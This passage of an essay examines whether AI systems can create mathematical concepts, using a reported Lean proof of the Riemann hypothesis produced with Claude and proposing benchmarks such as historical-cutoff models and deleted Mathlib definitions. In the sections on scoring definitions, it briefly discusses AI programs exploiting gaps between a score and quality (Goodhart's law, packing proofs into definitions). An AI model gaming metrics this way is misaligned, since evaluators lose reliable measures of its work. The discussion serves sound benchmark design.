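An earlier result about the same zeros is a clearer case of a better framework. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had proved along the way that more than two thirds of the non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line. Claude had tried 650 ideas that didn't work, according to Scientific American. The number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would leave room for exceptions, just as perfect squares exist even though 100% of whole numbers, in the limit, are not squares.

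Claude's August proof represented the problem with finite matrices. Within weeks, *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (Lamzouri, 2026) replaced that framework with one inequality about a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles that can have infinitely many dimensions. Lamzouri could then directly apply a known theorem by Hugh Montgomery about the spacing of the zeros, and the proof became shorter and conceptually simpler. Hilbert spaces are more than a century old, so Lamzouri improved the proof by choosing a better existing concept.

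### What the readable versions leave out

Several people immediately began writing out the proof for human readers. On 22 November, Rubinstein published a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and a main inequality, which is an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett describes a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, also written with Claude, that states exactly which steps it accepts without proof.

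The shortest version so far is Holtz (2026), *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which derives the hypothesis from a one-sided average of a sum over primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Holtz shows that these samples are enough to detect every zero to the right of the critical line, but she too leaves the arithmetic bound unproved.

Rubinstein and Holtz left much the same gap. Within two weeks people could explain why a ceiling implies the hypothesis, using tools any analytic number theorist knows, but the reason the ceiling holds was still mostly in the Lean code. If this proof leads to new concepts, they are most likely to come from explaining that reason. Holtz has taken a small step by expressing the missing estimate on a single space in a form that doesn't depend on a choice of basis, much as an arrow can be described by its length instead of its coordinates.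 Mathematicians often look for such descriptions when they turn a calculation into a definition.

In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao describes canonicalization as giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", and considers it the most valuable part of the process. Experts in the field have started to take an interest in the proof. On 1 December the Cambridge number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on it, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre.

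### Has anyone reused the idea?

The closest thing to reuse is the company Axiom's extension of the method, which McBurnett dates to within ten days of the announcement. Number systems such as the numbers a + b√2 have their own zeta functions, which add up one term for each ideal instead of one for each whole number. The extended Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about the zeros of these functions. Axiom's extension covers whole families of these number systems, but it still depends on three published theorems that the company has not formalized.

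This shows that the method does not rely on a special property of the ordinary whole numbers. But Alpöge expected the method to extend in this direction, and the question is the same one asked about more functions. The proof of the unit distance result had a wider reach in its first week, because people applied its technique to sums and products, a problem that looks quite different.

The theorem is easier to reuse than the idea behind it. Maier reports that volunteers combined the theorem with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. They needed only to know that the hypothesis is true.

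### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean, did not doubt the result, but he told The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). Thurston had made the same complaint about the four-colour theorem, where people also had an answer but no explanation.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think mathematicians should go further and reconsider what they mean by a proof. They argue that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and other people could then take up those ideas. A proof also lets readers convince themselves without trusting anyone's word. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and the usual explanation for their reliability is that they could, in principle, be turned into complete formal proofs. This makes formal proofs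 look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede want a different ideal, in which a proof must be intelligible and shareable and give people insight.

Their argument about trust is weaker than their argument about insight. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for checking it, and anyone with about 50 GB of memory and enough processors can run con-leche on it in a few minutes. That person has to trust some software, but doesn't have to take a mathematician's word. Getting insight from the proof is harder. Cutts (2026) calculates in *AI is turning math into a science* that just reading all 17 million lines would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days.

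Cutts also reports that, a year before the proof existed, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said he would not count a huge Lean file as a proof of the hypothesis and would not care that it existed. She replies that anyone who accepts Lean for verifying proofs has to accept this one. They disagree less than it seems, since Ellenberg was talking about what makes a proof worth having and Cutts about what makes a statement certain.

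Requiring a proof to be intelligible would not be enough by itself either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, news also came of a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, written entirely by a human, that claimed to prove the hypothesis. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

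## Is creating concepts a different ability from proving theorems?

People who say that machines can prove theorems but can't create concepts may mean one of three things:

- The two abilities differ in kind, so a machine could keep improving at proofs without getting any better at concepts.
- Today's machines are good at proofs and poor at concepts, which the next model might change.
- Only human understanding counts as progress in mathematics, so a concept or proof that no person understands is worth little.

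What machines do is evidence about the claims about ability, but it can't settle the claim about understanding, because that is a view about what mathematics is for. The main arguments in the debate often mix the three claims.

### Is mathematics a closed system like chess?

Bessis quotes a speech in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called mathematics "a closed system", like Go or chess. Hinton thought AI would become much better at it than people, perhaps within ten years. A closed system has fixed rules, so a program can practise against itself and use the rules to determine whether it has won, which is how programs mastered Go. Provers can practise similarly in Lean, because its kernel checks whether each attempted proof succeeds.

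The number theorist Michael Harris criticized a cruder version of the argument in Boston Review. It holds that AI will master mathematics because mathematics is a game, like Go, and a program mastered Go after sceptics said that AI never would. The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, because none of them states that what holds for one game holds for all. Hinton avoids this mistake by naming a property that he thinks mathematics shares with Go.

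But the rules of chess also determine which moves are best, although nobody can calculate this for the opening position. Ernst Zermelo's theorem of 1913 implies that in a finite game of this type, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Nothing comparable determines which definition is best. Lean allows any explicit definition, including that of a "blue" number, and its rules set no goal that would make one definition better than another.

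Axioms also don't determine which questions mathematicians ask. Venkatesh quotes Huntington's example of asking what "a and (b or c)" is equal to. Only one answer, "(a and b) or (a and c)", is consistent with the axioms, but someone still has to choose to ask the question.

So a machine can't learn from the rules which definitions to choose. It might learn this from something else, such as definitions that people have found useful. Hinton's argument gives no reason to expect this, though nothing in the reply suggests that it's impossible. His forecast of ten years for proofs now looks cautious.

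Asvin G. draws a different distinction between chess and mathematics. A chess player brings to each position concepts learned in earlier games, such as the "bad bishop", a bishop blocked by its own pawns, and these are nearly always enough. A mathematical problem can require a concept that doesn't exist yet, as the domino puzzle requires colours. He suggests that mathematicians begin to suspect they lack the right concepts when many special cases and partial results have barely changed their beliefs about a conjecture. In his view, AlphaGo, AlphaProof and large language models all work with a fixed set of concepts, like a chess player in the middle of a game.

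This is true of a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which normally don't change while it works on a problem. But the model also writes as it reasons, and it can define a term on one page and use it on the next, as people do. Nothing in its design rules out inventing a concept this way, but the experts who read models' proofs in 2026 found few examples.

### Can anyone score a definition?

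Anyone with Lean can check a formal proof. Bessis points out that choosing problems, building concepts and simplifying other people's work have no objective test of this kind. Provers improve by practising on tasks that a program can mark automatically. If no program can mark a definition, this practice should make them much better at proving theorems but hardly better at building concepts. Bessis sees a real possibility that AI will reach supremacy in problem solving long before it is even adequate at building concepts.

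One reply is that a program can judge a definition by its effect on proofs. The prover E solved Boolos's problem only with new definitions, and much faster when the researchers combined the two definitions into one, so its solving times can also be used to rank the two versions. DreamCoder chose its vocabulary in a similar way, keeping the pieces of code that most shortened its solutions.

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, objects that a program trained to rank definitions learns only an existing proxy for quality. Mathematicians want notions they can build on, but when the program has to choose, nobody knows yet what they will build. Gangloff's study of Mathlib supports this, since nothing about a definition's form predicted how much people later used it.

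A score can also become misleading once a program optimizes for it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He thinks generative AI is especially likely to exploit any difference between a score and the quality it stands for. A program that optimized only for short proofs would choose the compact edition of the Riemann proof, but Sernau gave human readers a version four times as long.

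These objections show that scores for definitions come late and are easy to distort, but not that definitions can't be scored. A machine might also get the scores sooner. Mathematicians spent much of the century between Legendre's symbol and Artin's finding the theorems that showed the symbol's worth. A prover that can attempt 4,000 problems in one project could test a new definition on all of them.

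Practice at proving theorems may be able to teach people to create concepts. Mathematicians gave each other credit mostly for theorems, and they still invented groups, ideals and schemes.

### The theorem economy

Bessis calls this system of credit the theorem economy. He jokes that under its unwritten rules, definitions earn no points and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. He announced what he considers his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk in Lausanne and never wrote out the proof. He later realised that claiming the result had removed anyone else's incentive to write one. He made his name by proving the K(π,1) conjecture, but he calls the David who found that proof "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician.

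In his view the system worked because solving a big conjecture was a "cryptographic proof" of conceptual innovation. In cryptography, someone can prove that they hold a secret by producing an answer that is very hard to find without it but easy to check. Similarly, theorems are so hard for people to prove that settling a big conjecture usually required patiently building new concepts, so a committee that couldn't judge the concepts could count the theorems instead.

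Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, similarly thinks that mathematicians prize open problems partly because solving one is the easiest way to verify that somebody has done something new and interesting (*Math after AI*, Windows on Theory). He adds that mathematicians have not always emphasised theorems. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians won jobs through equation-solving duels, and people remember Euclid and al-Khwarizmi as much for organising known results as for new discoveries.

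Even before AI, proving a famous conjecture was not reliable evidence of creating new concepts. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest way to pack equal balls. The proof used more than 100,000 lines of computer code. According to Boston Review, the referees "became exhausted and quit" after years of checking. Hales then led an eleven-year project to produce a formal proof. His work settled the conjecture, but a large part of it was calculation.

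Finding the right concepts can also be the harder part of a paper full of theorems. Bessis quotes Scholze on diamonds, geometric objects that extend his perfectoid spaces. Scholze had a rough idea of them for a long time, but needed several months, perhaps a year, to find the name, and another two or three years to write down the correct definition among many close variants. He said that finding the definitions, rather than the proofs, was by far the main difficulty of his paper on their cohomology. This is good evidence that one task can be much harder than the other for the same person. It is weaker evidence that they use separate abilities, because Scholze also thinks that mathematicians find the right definitions through problems they can't solve without them.

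For machines, the link between proving and understanding has become much looser. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, predicted in March that mathematicians would increasingly see the ability to prove theorems separated from the reasoning needed to discover and understand the proofs. In April Bessis described what he called the nuclear scenario, in which an AI lab produces a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can read. The real proof came seven months later:

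| | Bessis's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A year later | Seven months later |
| Who finds the proof | A secret team at an AI lab, with billions of dollars of computing | One mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude |
| Length in Lean | 2 million lines | 17 million lines, then about 300,000 five days later |
| Explanation | None that people can follow | None at first, then guides that leave the hardest step unexplained |
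| Public reaction | People dismiss mathematicians' objections as those of sore losers | Mixed |

Bessis didn't expect this exact scenario, but he was right that a theorem would no longer guarantee that conceptual work had been done. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between areas. Zador, who is not a mathematician, reports that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the chess computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The comparison suits the length of the proof better than its central idea, since the chain of theta lifts came from an analogy with Stepanov's method. But the chain is only one construction inside a proof, and mathematicians had expected much more.

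Bessis was too pessimistic about what would follow. He thought nobody would tidy up Math, Inc.'s sphere-packing proof because the company had already taken the credit for formalizing Viazovska's theorem. After the Riemann proof, people began shortening and explaining it within days. One likely reason for the difference is that mathematicians already understood Viazovska's theorem, whereas whoever first explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true will earn much credit.

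The public reaction was also less one-sided than he had feared. Yates wrote that people would remember the proof as the moment when they realised AI had overtaken humans. But Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, treated its unreadability as a flaw in the proof rather than a failing of mathematicians. Landymore also reported that Alpöge later said he was joking when he put the unpublished prose draft at 250,000 pages. The draft has about 60,000 pages.

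### Would a machine need fewer concepts?

Asvin G. thinks people build concepts to make up for limited computing power, so a solver with more of it might search longer and build fewer concepts. If so, a machine that "plows ahead" where a person would introduce a definition may simply need one less.

Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes shows the trade-off between theory and computation. It combines a theoretical argument for all large numbers with a computer check of the cases below about 10²⁷. A theoretical argument that worked only from 10¹⁰⁰⁰ upwards would have left too many cases for a computer to check, while one that worked from 1,000 would have left few enough to check by hand.

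Speed is only a limited substitute for theory, though, and no amount of speed is enough for Boolos's problem. A ten-step proof with a hundred choices at each step has 10²⁰ possible sequences. A machine that searches a billion times faster can try 10²⁹ sequences in the same time, which covers only fourteen steps. If good concepts reduce the choices at each step to three, 10²⁰ sequences cover 41 steps. So if machines need fewer explicit concepts than people do, it is probably mainly because training has given them good implicit ones, not because they calculate faster.

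Asvin G. leaves open the possibility that machines can create explicit concepts. He suggests that a program could look for structures that recur in its proofs and turn them into definitions, which is probably how "normal subgroup" got its name. Researchers could also read concepts out of a network's internal workings. His most ambitious suggestion is to have machines design new systems of axioms and judge them by how much mathematics they make possible, as Grothendieck did with schemes. He describes these as research programmes, not working algorithms. At present, reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards and penalties, mostly improves their habits without naming new concepts.

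Venkatesh agrees that machines and concepts compete, because both save people mental effort. Once machines can do routine proofs in number theory, people may have less reason to reduce problems modulo a prime. But concepts also help people communicate, and a concept that works for thinking may not work for explaining. He and two colleagues worked out much of a theory of "hyperspherical varieties" before they had a definition. They had examples, ways to make new ones, and a list of properties that every example should have. He finds their later definition, which has five axioms, less intuitive but much easier to explain to people outside the project.

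This gives machines a reason to create explicit concepts even if they could think without them. A company can copy a whole network, including every implicit concept it has learned, but can't easily transfer just one of those concepts to a person or a different network.

A machine might also prefer different definitions of the same concept. Textbooks usually define a group by three or four axioms. Venkatesh describes how William McCune used the prover Otter to show that one is enough:

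x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

If this equation holds for all x, y, z and u, the operations · and ⁻¹ are the multiplication and inverse of a group. Checking the equation in an ordinary group is easy, because z cancels with its inverse, and then y and x cancel too. Deriving the group axioms from the equation takes about thirty lines, and Venkatesh challenges his readers to get from one line to the next. He says he could never use this definition in his course.

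He thinks machines might lead people to rewrite the language of mathematics so thoroughly that mathematicians of today and of the near future could hardly understand each other. Similar rewritings have happened before. Weil complained in 1944, in the introduction to his book on algebraic geometry, that some of his contemporaries seemed to be preparing the fate of Babel for mathematics. Within two decades, algebraic geometers had replaced Weil's language.

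The argument from computing power therefore explains why machines might create fewer concepts, or different ones, but does not show that they lack the ability. It also predicts that they will create explicit concepts when a problem is too hard to solve otherwise. A machine that could write 17 million lines could apparently solve the Riemann hypothesis without them.

### Are machines only harvesting old ideas?

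Bessis calls the unnoticed connections in existing mathematics an "overhang". For example, one mathematician states a problem, another creates a concept for some other purpose, and a third notices that the concept solves the problem and takes the credit. He expects the overhang to be gigantic, because a professional mathematician has typically read a few hundred articles out of millions, less than 0.1%, while a company can train a language model on nearly all of them. On this argument, machines' recent successes reflect how much of the literature they have read and don't show that they can create anything.

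There is evidence that AI systems draw on existing methods when they do mathematics. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture used existing algebraic number theory, and Roman Sauer recognised his own method in two of OpenAI's solutions. Collas cites a study that found that language models' research ideas cluster more around connecting topics and combining methods than those in human papers do. Daniel Litt, whom Bessis quotes, found that the literature contained answers or near-answers to two of the ten problems in First Proof's first batch, and that most models used them. But access to the literature doesn't guarantee success. A sketch of a proof was available for a third problem, and no model solved it.

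The usual reply is that people also recombine old ideas. Bessis's best idea turned out to be essentially equivalent to an existing construction in algebraic K-theory, and he thinks a good language model might have noticed the similarity early and reached the result before he did. He suspects that common notions of creativity and innovation are ill-founded.

Connecting two subjects can also require new concepts. John McKay noticed that 196,883, a number from the study of a huge collection of symmetries called the Monster, is one less than 196,884, which appears in the series for the function j. A connection seemed so absurd that mathematicians called it "moonshine". Richard Borcherds proved that it was real, using new kinds of algebra he had introduced, and won a Fields Medal for this in 1998. A program could easily detect that the two numbers differ by one, but that was a small part of the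 work.

Something similar happens outside mathematics. Asvin G. gives the example of Dmitri Mendeleev, who combined two known ideas, the weights of the chemical elements and the families of elements that behave alike, into the periodic table. The table had gaps, and he used them to predict the properties of an undiscovered element, which chemists found in 1875 and called gallium.

Bessis notes that the person who makes a connection usually also introduces new concepts and problems, which adds to the overhang. This suggests that looking at what machines leave for others to use is a better test than asking whether their ideas are original. So far they have left methods and theorems. People applied the unit distance technique to sums and products within a week, and several papers already use the result that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Nobody has yet pointed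 to a machine's definition that mathematicians have adopted in this way.

The overhang argument has a weakness too, because nobody can measure the overhang. Its supporters could explain any success by a machine, however surprising, as something already hidden in the literature. Unless they say in advance what would count as going beyond the literature, no evidence can count against the argument.

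### Who turns a proof into a theory?

Tao asks his readers to assume that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics. He then works out what mathematicians want from solving problems. Counting solutions is not enough, because many would be wrong. Requiring verification is not enough either, because a verified proof can be one that nobody understands. He arrives at five stages:

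1. Somebody finds a proof.
2. Somebody verifies it.
3. The authors explain it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. The result enters the standard theory of the field.

He expects AI to speed up the early stages so much that proofs pile up in the later ones. The last stage, canonicalization, is the slowest. He regards it as the most valuable and "least amenable to optimization by AI tools", because it requires broad agreement among mathematicians. Language models depend on it, since they learn from theories that people have developed and reworked over centuries.

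When people write up a proof, they usually leave traces of the difficulties they had, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. Tao worries that AI can remove these traces and leave a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. He reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

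His paper is sometimes relevant to concepts, but he does not argue that machines can't create them. He sets aside theory building, which he considers at least equally important and in need of its own analysis. In canonicalization, mathematicians rework a result, often changing its definitions, and come to agree on the new version. Only people can reach that agreement, but a machine can help with the reworking.

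People disagree about how well it can do so. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more optimistic than Tao in their essay *Mathematics of the Future*, which McBurnett quotes. They imagine AI agents turning a vast library of machine-found mathematics into a form people can use, with mathematicians interpreting it. They also expect AI to help people ask new questions. Etingof has worked part-time as a consultant for Anthropic since July, and says he held these views before then.

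Barak writes more bluntly in Windows on Theory that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing explanations or building theories is "bound to be disappointed". He also thinks that people will be able to keep up with what AI discovers, because they have always handled complexity by finding more powerful abstractions, which is why undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics. He expects abstraction to let AI compress its discoveries into a form that people can follow, even if they don't check every step. This history shows that people can absorb very complicated ideas once somebody has found the right abstractions, but not that machines can find them.

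The weeks after the Riemann proof gave both sides some support. Anthropic's staff and Claude shortened the proof by a factor of 58, and Rubinstein followed his AI-written guide with a 45-page outline of the shortened version. In April, Bessis had rated leading models' ability to canonicalize results as barely above zero, so this is rapid progress. But nobody has yet explained the central inequality. In Ilin and Nugent's earlier project, the programs built good interfaces when asked, but their definitions hardly improved. Machines have become useful for shortening and explaining proofs sooner than for choosing the concepts used to state them.

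Tao, Bessis, Etingof and Gerovitch all want mathematicians to give more credit for this later work. Etingof and Gerovitch compare the profession to a city that uses gold as money. When strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone that can make gold at will, gold can no longer serve as currency. They think teaching, explaining and connecting results should now earn the recognition that proving theorems used to earn.

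### Does only human understanding count?

Some mathematicians expect machines to surpass them at proofs and don't think this undermines their work. In a March essay that Bessis quotes, Jeremy Avigad wrote that AI "will soon be able to prove theorems better than we do". He urged mathematicians to remember their strengths as problem solvers and theory builders, and to take charge of how AI enters the subject. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) gives the more general reason that people want more from mathematics than true statements, and ultimately want to understand.

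The philosopher Yehuda Rav made a similar point in 1999 with an imaginary machine called PYTHIAGORA, which immediately answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. Rav thought mathematicians would lose a great deal if they relied on such a machine and stopped proving things, because proofs also contain methods, constructions and conceptual distinctions that people use elsewhere. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, observes that current AI, unlike Rav's machine, also supplies proofs. He accepts that people may learn real methods from them, but expects the number of correct proofs to grow much faster than anyone's understanding.

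Tao turns this concern into a rule that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He also considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, the Riemann proof that Alpöge released was incomplete, since he had not mastered large parts of it. De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that human insight is part of what a proof is.

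These are reasonable views about what to value, but they aren't evidence of what machines can do. Suppose a program invented a notion of multiplicity for sums over primes, and other programs used it to settle twenty open problems before any person understood it. Someone who values only human understanding could say that mathematics had not yet gained anything, but could no longer say that machines are unable to create useful concepts.

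Collas uses "understanding" to mean human understanding and leaves open whether a machine could have its own. He wrote in August that no system yet chooses which definitions are worth making, but that he knows of nothing that would prevent one from proposing its own definitions.

Whether a machine could understand mathematics depends partly on what understanding is, and Harris reports in Boston Review that philosophers disagree about this. Some think understanding a proof means being able to reconstruct the plan behind it. Others think it consists of the abilities that let someone reason successfully, and on that view a machine that reasons well enough would understand. Venkatesh prefers Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh's definition of mathematics as "the study of mental objects with reproducible properties", which puts human minds at the centre.

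Collas argues that even if machines choose the concepts, someone must still recognise when a choice is good. If only human understanding counts, a person must do this. Without that assumption, other machines could show that a concept is good by using it.

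## Could a machine have reached the historical concepts unaided?

Kummer worked out his ideal factors without being able to read about them. Today's language models can't be put in his position, because their training texts include Dedekind's definition, the textbooks that teach it and Mathlib's formal version. If a model produces ideals when given a description of the failure of unique factorisation, it is probably just reproducing what was in those texts. No machine has invented ideals or schemes, but no capable machine has been tested without first being trained on texts that describe them.

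Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared forecasts by models given this instruction with forecasts by models that lacked the later knowledge. The instructed models wrote reasoning that seemed to respect the date, but their forecasts still reflected what had happened afterwards. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that such instructions are especially unreliable when the later knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. Most of modern algebra bears on ideals indirectly.

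In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's terminology. This stops a model from recognising a discovery by its name, but the model could still recognise it by its structure.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making a model unlearn a result, together with everything that implies it, and then checking whether the model can derive it again from permitted axioms. It recommends starting with small pilots in mathematics. Ideals would be a difficult case, because removing everything that implies them would remove much of algebra, while leaving some of that material would reveal the concept. A model may also stop mentioning a result but still retain it.

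### Models trained only on old texts

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, suggest judging AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. According to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), a project called Machina Mirabilis has attempted a version of Hassabis's test.

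Several groups have trained language models entirely on historical text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared their own TypewriterLM with others. The table shows how well the models answered school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%, and how often they could describe an event from before their cutoff and give its year:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Science questions | Events recalled |
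|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | not tested |

Models with older cutoffs are weaker, partly because less text survives. The quality of the text matters too, since every page has to be transcribed from paper. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription programs make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

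Later knowledge also gets into the training texts in other ways, such as through a wrong date in a catalogue or a modern editor's footnote. Although talkie's texts were supposed to end in 1930, it could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a series in which a library had given every volume the date of the first. They found that no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the later events they asked about. That figure offers limited reassurance, because the models recalled few events of any period, and a single page could reveal a mathematical definition.

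Teaching a historical model to hold a conversation can also contaminate it. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie started writing in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building every training answer from the words of a source written before 1913, plus a few common words such as "the".

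No one seems to have published a test of whether a historical model can invent a mathematical concept. Levine and colleagues give Turing's 1936 paper as an example of a later discovery to test for, but they don't report trying it. Their corpus is mostly English, and the book in which Hilbert and Ackermann posed the question Turing answered is in German.

In the closest result, which concerns programming, Levine and colleagues showed talkie, whose training texts predate digital computers, a few Python programs and asked it to write others. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In its best answer, it changed a plus sign to a minus, turning a program that shifts each letter five places forward into one that shifts it back. Larger historical models did slightly better, but still far worse than models trained on the web.

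### Withholding zero

Training a model on arithmetic gives researchers much tighter control over what it has seen. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether small language models could work out how zero behaves. They trained the models on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. In these sums, 0 never appeared on the left and was never the whole answer, though the models did see the symbol in answers such as 10. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

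Some of the models had first learned English from web pages from which the researchers had removed mathematical symbols and replaced most numerals with words. None of the models learned to handle zero, with or without English. Adding problems that contained zero to the training data helped quickly:

- With 64 such problems, the model that had learned English solved more than 60% of the test.
- With 1,024, it solved more than 90%.
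- A model without English needed about twice as many problems to do equally well.

The failure was partly specific to zero. When the researchers also withheld other digits, the models did best with middle digits such as 4 and 5, and worst with 0 and 9. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model can place a missing digit between its neighbours more easily than beyond the end of the range.

This experiment is well controlled, but its models were small. All but two had at most 124 million parameters, and those two, with about a billion each, also failed. The models had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps. They were tested on whether their sums were correct, not on whether they could define zero, and they had to guess that a symbol they had seen only as a final digit could also stand alone. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a large model could do with time to reason.

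Researchers could also test larger models on concepts that have no history. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. In mathematics, researchers could have a program generate an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic that one hidden notion makes simple, then ask a model to find that notion. The model could not have learned the answer from existing text, but the designers would have to think of the notion first, so the test would favour the kinds of concept that people already know how to hide in this way.

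### Withholding a definition from a library

In a formal library such as Mathlib, one could remove a concept exactly by deleting its definition and everything that depends on it, then ask a system to supply a replacement. The system would succeed if a prover could then recover deleted theorems that can be stated without the deleted definition. No benchmark of this kind seems to exist. Kasaura and colleagues did the reverse by giving their system notions that Mathlib lacked and asking for theorems about them.

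Removing ideals from Mathlib would take more than deleting one entry, because Mathlib defines an ideal as a special case of a more general structure called a submodule. A system that still had submodules could restore ideals in one line. The system could also build the desired theorem into its definition, for example by defining a "good" number as one for which the theorem holds. To prevent this, the testers would have to lock the system's definition before showing it the theorems.

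Provers trained on Mathlib would still have learned the original definition. Testers could avoid this by using a definition that mathematicians have found but not yet published, as First Proof did with theorems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) considers unsolved problems better still, provided that testers record the question, the available information, the system's settings and any human help before anyone knows the result. However, a system might solve the problem without defining anything, which would leave its ability to create concepts untested.

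### Counting definitions and their later use

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 200 open conjectures chosen at random from recent papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and about 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the model. The answers contained many lemmas but very few definitions of the models' own. This supports what Litt and others noticed in smaller samples, although Jenne and colleagues note that definitions are only one sign of novelty. Many of the conjectures may not have needed a new definition. A standard example refuted some of them, and in one case the proposed counterexample was a graph with a single vertex.

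Anyone can inflate the number of definitions by asking a model to write more. Counting how often other people later use them is more informative. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) does something similar for research questions, with a pilot in astronomy. A system reads only literature from before a chosen date and proposes questions, which are scored by how much work researchers later put into them. The protocol can control which papers the system looks up, but not what the model learned in training, and the paper lists this as a known risk.

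A definition could count as successful if mathematicians who had no part in creating it use it on problems they weren't thinking of when it appeared. Counting uses by AI programs would make this test easy to distort, since a company could have thousands of agents build on one another's definitions. The test would also be slow, since Galois's groups would have looked like a failure for decades.

### Measuring how much a definition shortens proofs

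A faster test is to rewrite existing proofs with a new definition and compare their total length before and after, counting the definition. A system can game this by packing a long piece of one proof into a definition that is useful nowhere else. The test would be harder to game if the system developed its definition from half of the proofs and the testers measured how much it shortened the other half.

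The test still doesn't measure what a concept makes possible. Asvin G. gives the example of writing numbers in decimal instead of Roman numerals. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its decimal digits is, so 47 isn't, because 4 + 7 = 11 isn't. Someone could notice this pattern in decimal examples, but Roman numerals such as XLVII don't show it. A score based on proofs written in Roman numerals would give decimal notation no credit for a theorem that nobody had thought to state.

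Asvin G. also suggests that a good concept is one that others can absorb from examples. Testers could check this by giving a different solver a definition and a few worked examples, and measuring how many new problems it solves with and without them. The comparison is only fair if the examples don't contain the method for solving the new problems.

### Asking experts

*GAUSS* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical skills, includes tasks that require creating a new problem or definition. Judges give 2 points for an original answer that could lead to further work, 1 for a new perspective on a familiar idea, and 0 for a valid answer that is close to standard material.

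Under this scheme, a correct definition of ideals would score 0 today but would have deserved 2 in 1843. Judges therefore need to know what the system could have read as well as what it wrote. They should also see definitions by people and machines mixed together and written in the same style, or they may reward fluent prose. Even careful judges can be wrong about a new idea, as Galois's referees were. Experts can show that a definition is confused or trivial more reliably than they can predict that it will matter.

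### Is creating concepts a single ability?

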